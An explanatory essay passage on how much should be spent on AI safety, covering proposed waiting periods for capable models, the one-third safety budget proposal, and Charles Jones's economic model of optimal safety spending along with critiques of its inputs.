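Proposals often include precise numbers that can be mistaken for forecasts. In his essay, Amodei proposes a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next ones, except for safety work. Anthropic's own voluntary waiting period is 14 days, according to Scripps News. The 14-day period is evidence of what the company will do, whereas the 60 to 90 days is what its chief executive thinks all companies should have to do.

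The most common proposal for a safety budget is one-third of AI research and development spending. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) urged large technology companies and public funders to put at least that share into safety and ethical use. They contrasted it with the estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications that deal with safety. The one-third share is a judgment about priorities rather than a calculated figure, and it covers more than the research on advanced AI that McAleese counts.

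By Glass.ai's count, safety staff made up no more than 3.4 percent of the workforce at four developers. If safety had the same share of research spending, and research budgets quadrupled each year, safety spending would have to multiply by about 8.6 each year to reach one-third of those budgets in three years. Developers probably could not find enough experienced researchers to spend the money well. They could reach the target much faster by relabelling alignment training, security and content filters as safety, and a law requiring a fixed percentage would encourage this.

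In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates how much safety spending the danger from AI would justify. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of its GDP to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk of a catastrophe from AI is at least that large. His model suggests that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year could be justified, even if people place no value on future generations. For the United States, 1 percent is about $300 billion, some 170 times the amount forecast in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* for its leading funders in 2026.

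The result is so large mainly because of the value economists assign to a life. American agencies use about $10 million, based largely on how much extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

Whether the money should be spent depends on how much risk it removes. A simplified version of the problem, much simpler than Jones's own model, shows how. Let *V* be the value of a life, *δ* the risk without any safety spending and *x* the spending per person, and suppose that spending reduces the risk to δ × e^(−αx). A larger *α* means that each dollar removes more risk. People gain the most from spending when the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, which gives

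x = ln(α × V × δ) ÷ α

If α × V × δ is less than 1, even the first dollar isn't worth spending.

If the risk is 1 percent, a life is valued at $10 million, and spending $5,000 per person would halve the risk, then the best amount to spend is about $19,000 per person, or roughly 2 percent of GDP a year for ten years. If halving the risk took $100,000 per person instead, the best amount would be zero. Nobody has measured which figure is closer to the truth, and there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate it.

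Critics can also question the other inputs. The risk estimates are opinions, and experts disagree about them by large factors. The value of a life is estimated from the small risks workers accept, which may be a poor guide to a danger that everyone faces at once. The formula assumes that more spending always makes people safer, but safety research might increase the risk if it helps developers build more capable systems sooner. Jones's comparison with Covid-19 is also weak, because the cost in 2020 was mostly lost output from people staying at home. This is evidence that a society will give up a great deal of output to avoid deaths once a danger is visible, but weaker evidence of what it will spend on research in advance.

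Even if every input were right, the model would estimate what a country should spend, while companies make most of the decisions discussed here. By this reasoning, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth a total of $34 trillion to 340 million Americans. Removing a 1 percent risk of losing their entire investment is worth $13 billion to Anthropic's shareholders, with the company valued at about $1.3 trillion. The country's stake is about 2,600 times as large. Jones's result would help to forecast a developer's budget only if regulation or legal liability made the company pay for more of the harm to everyone else.
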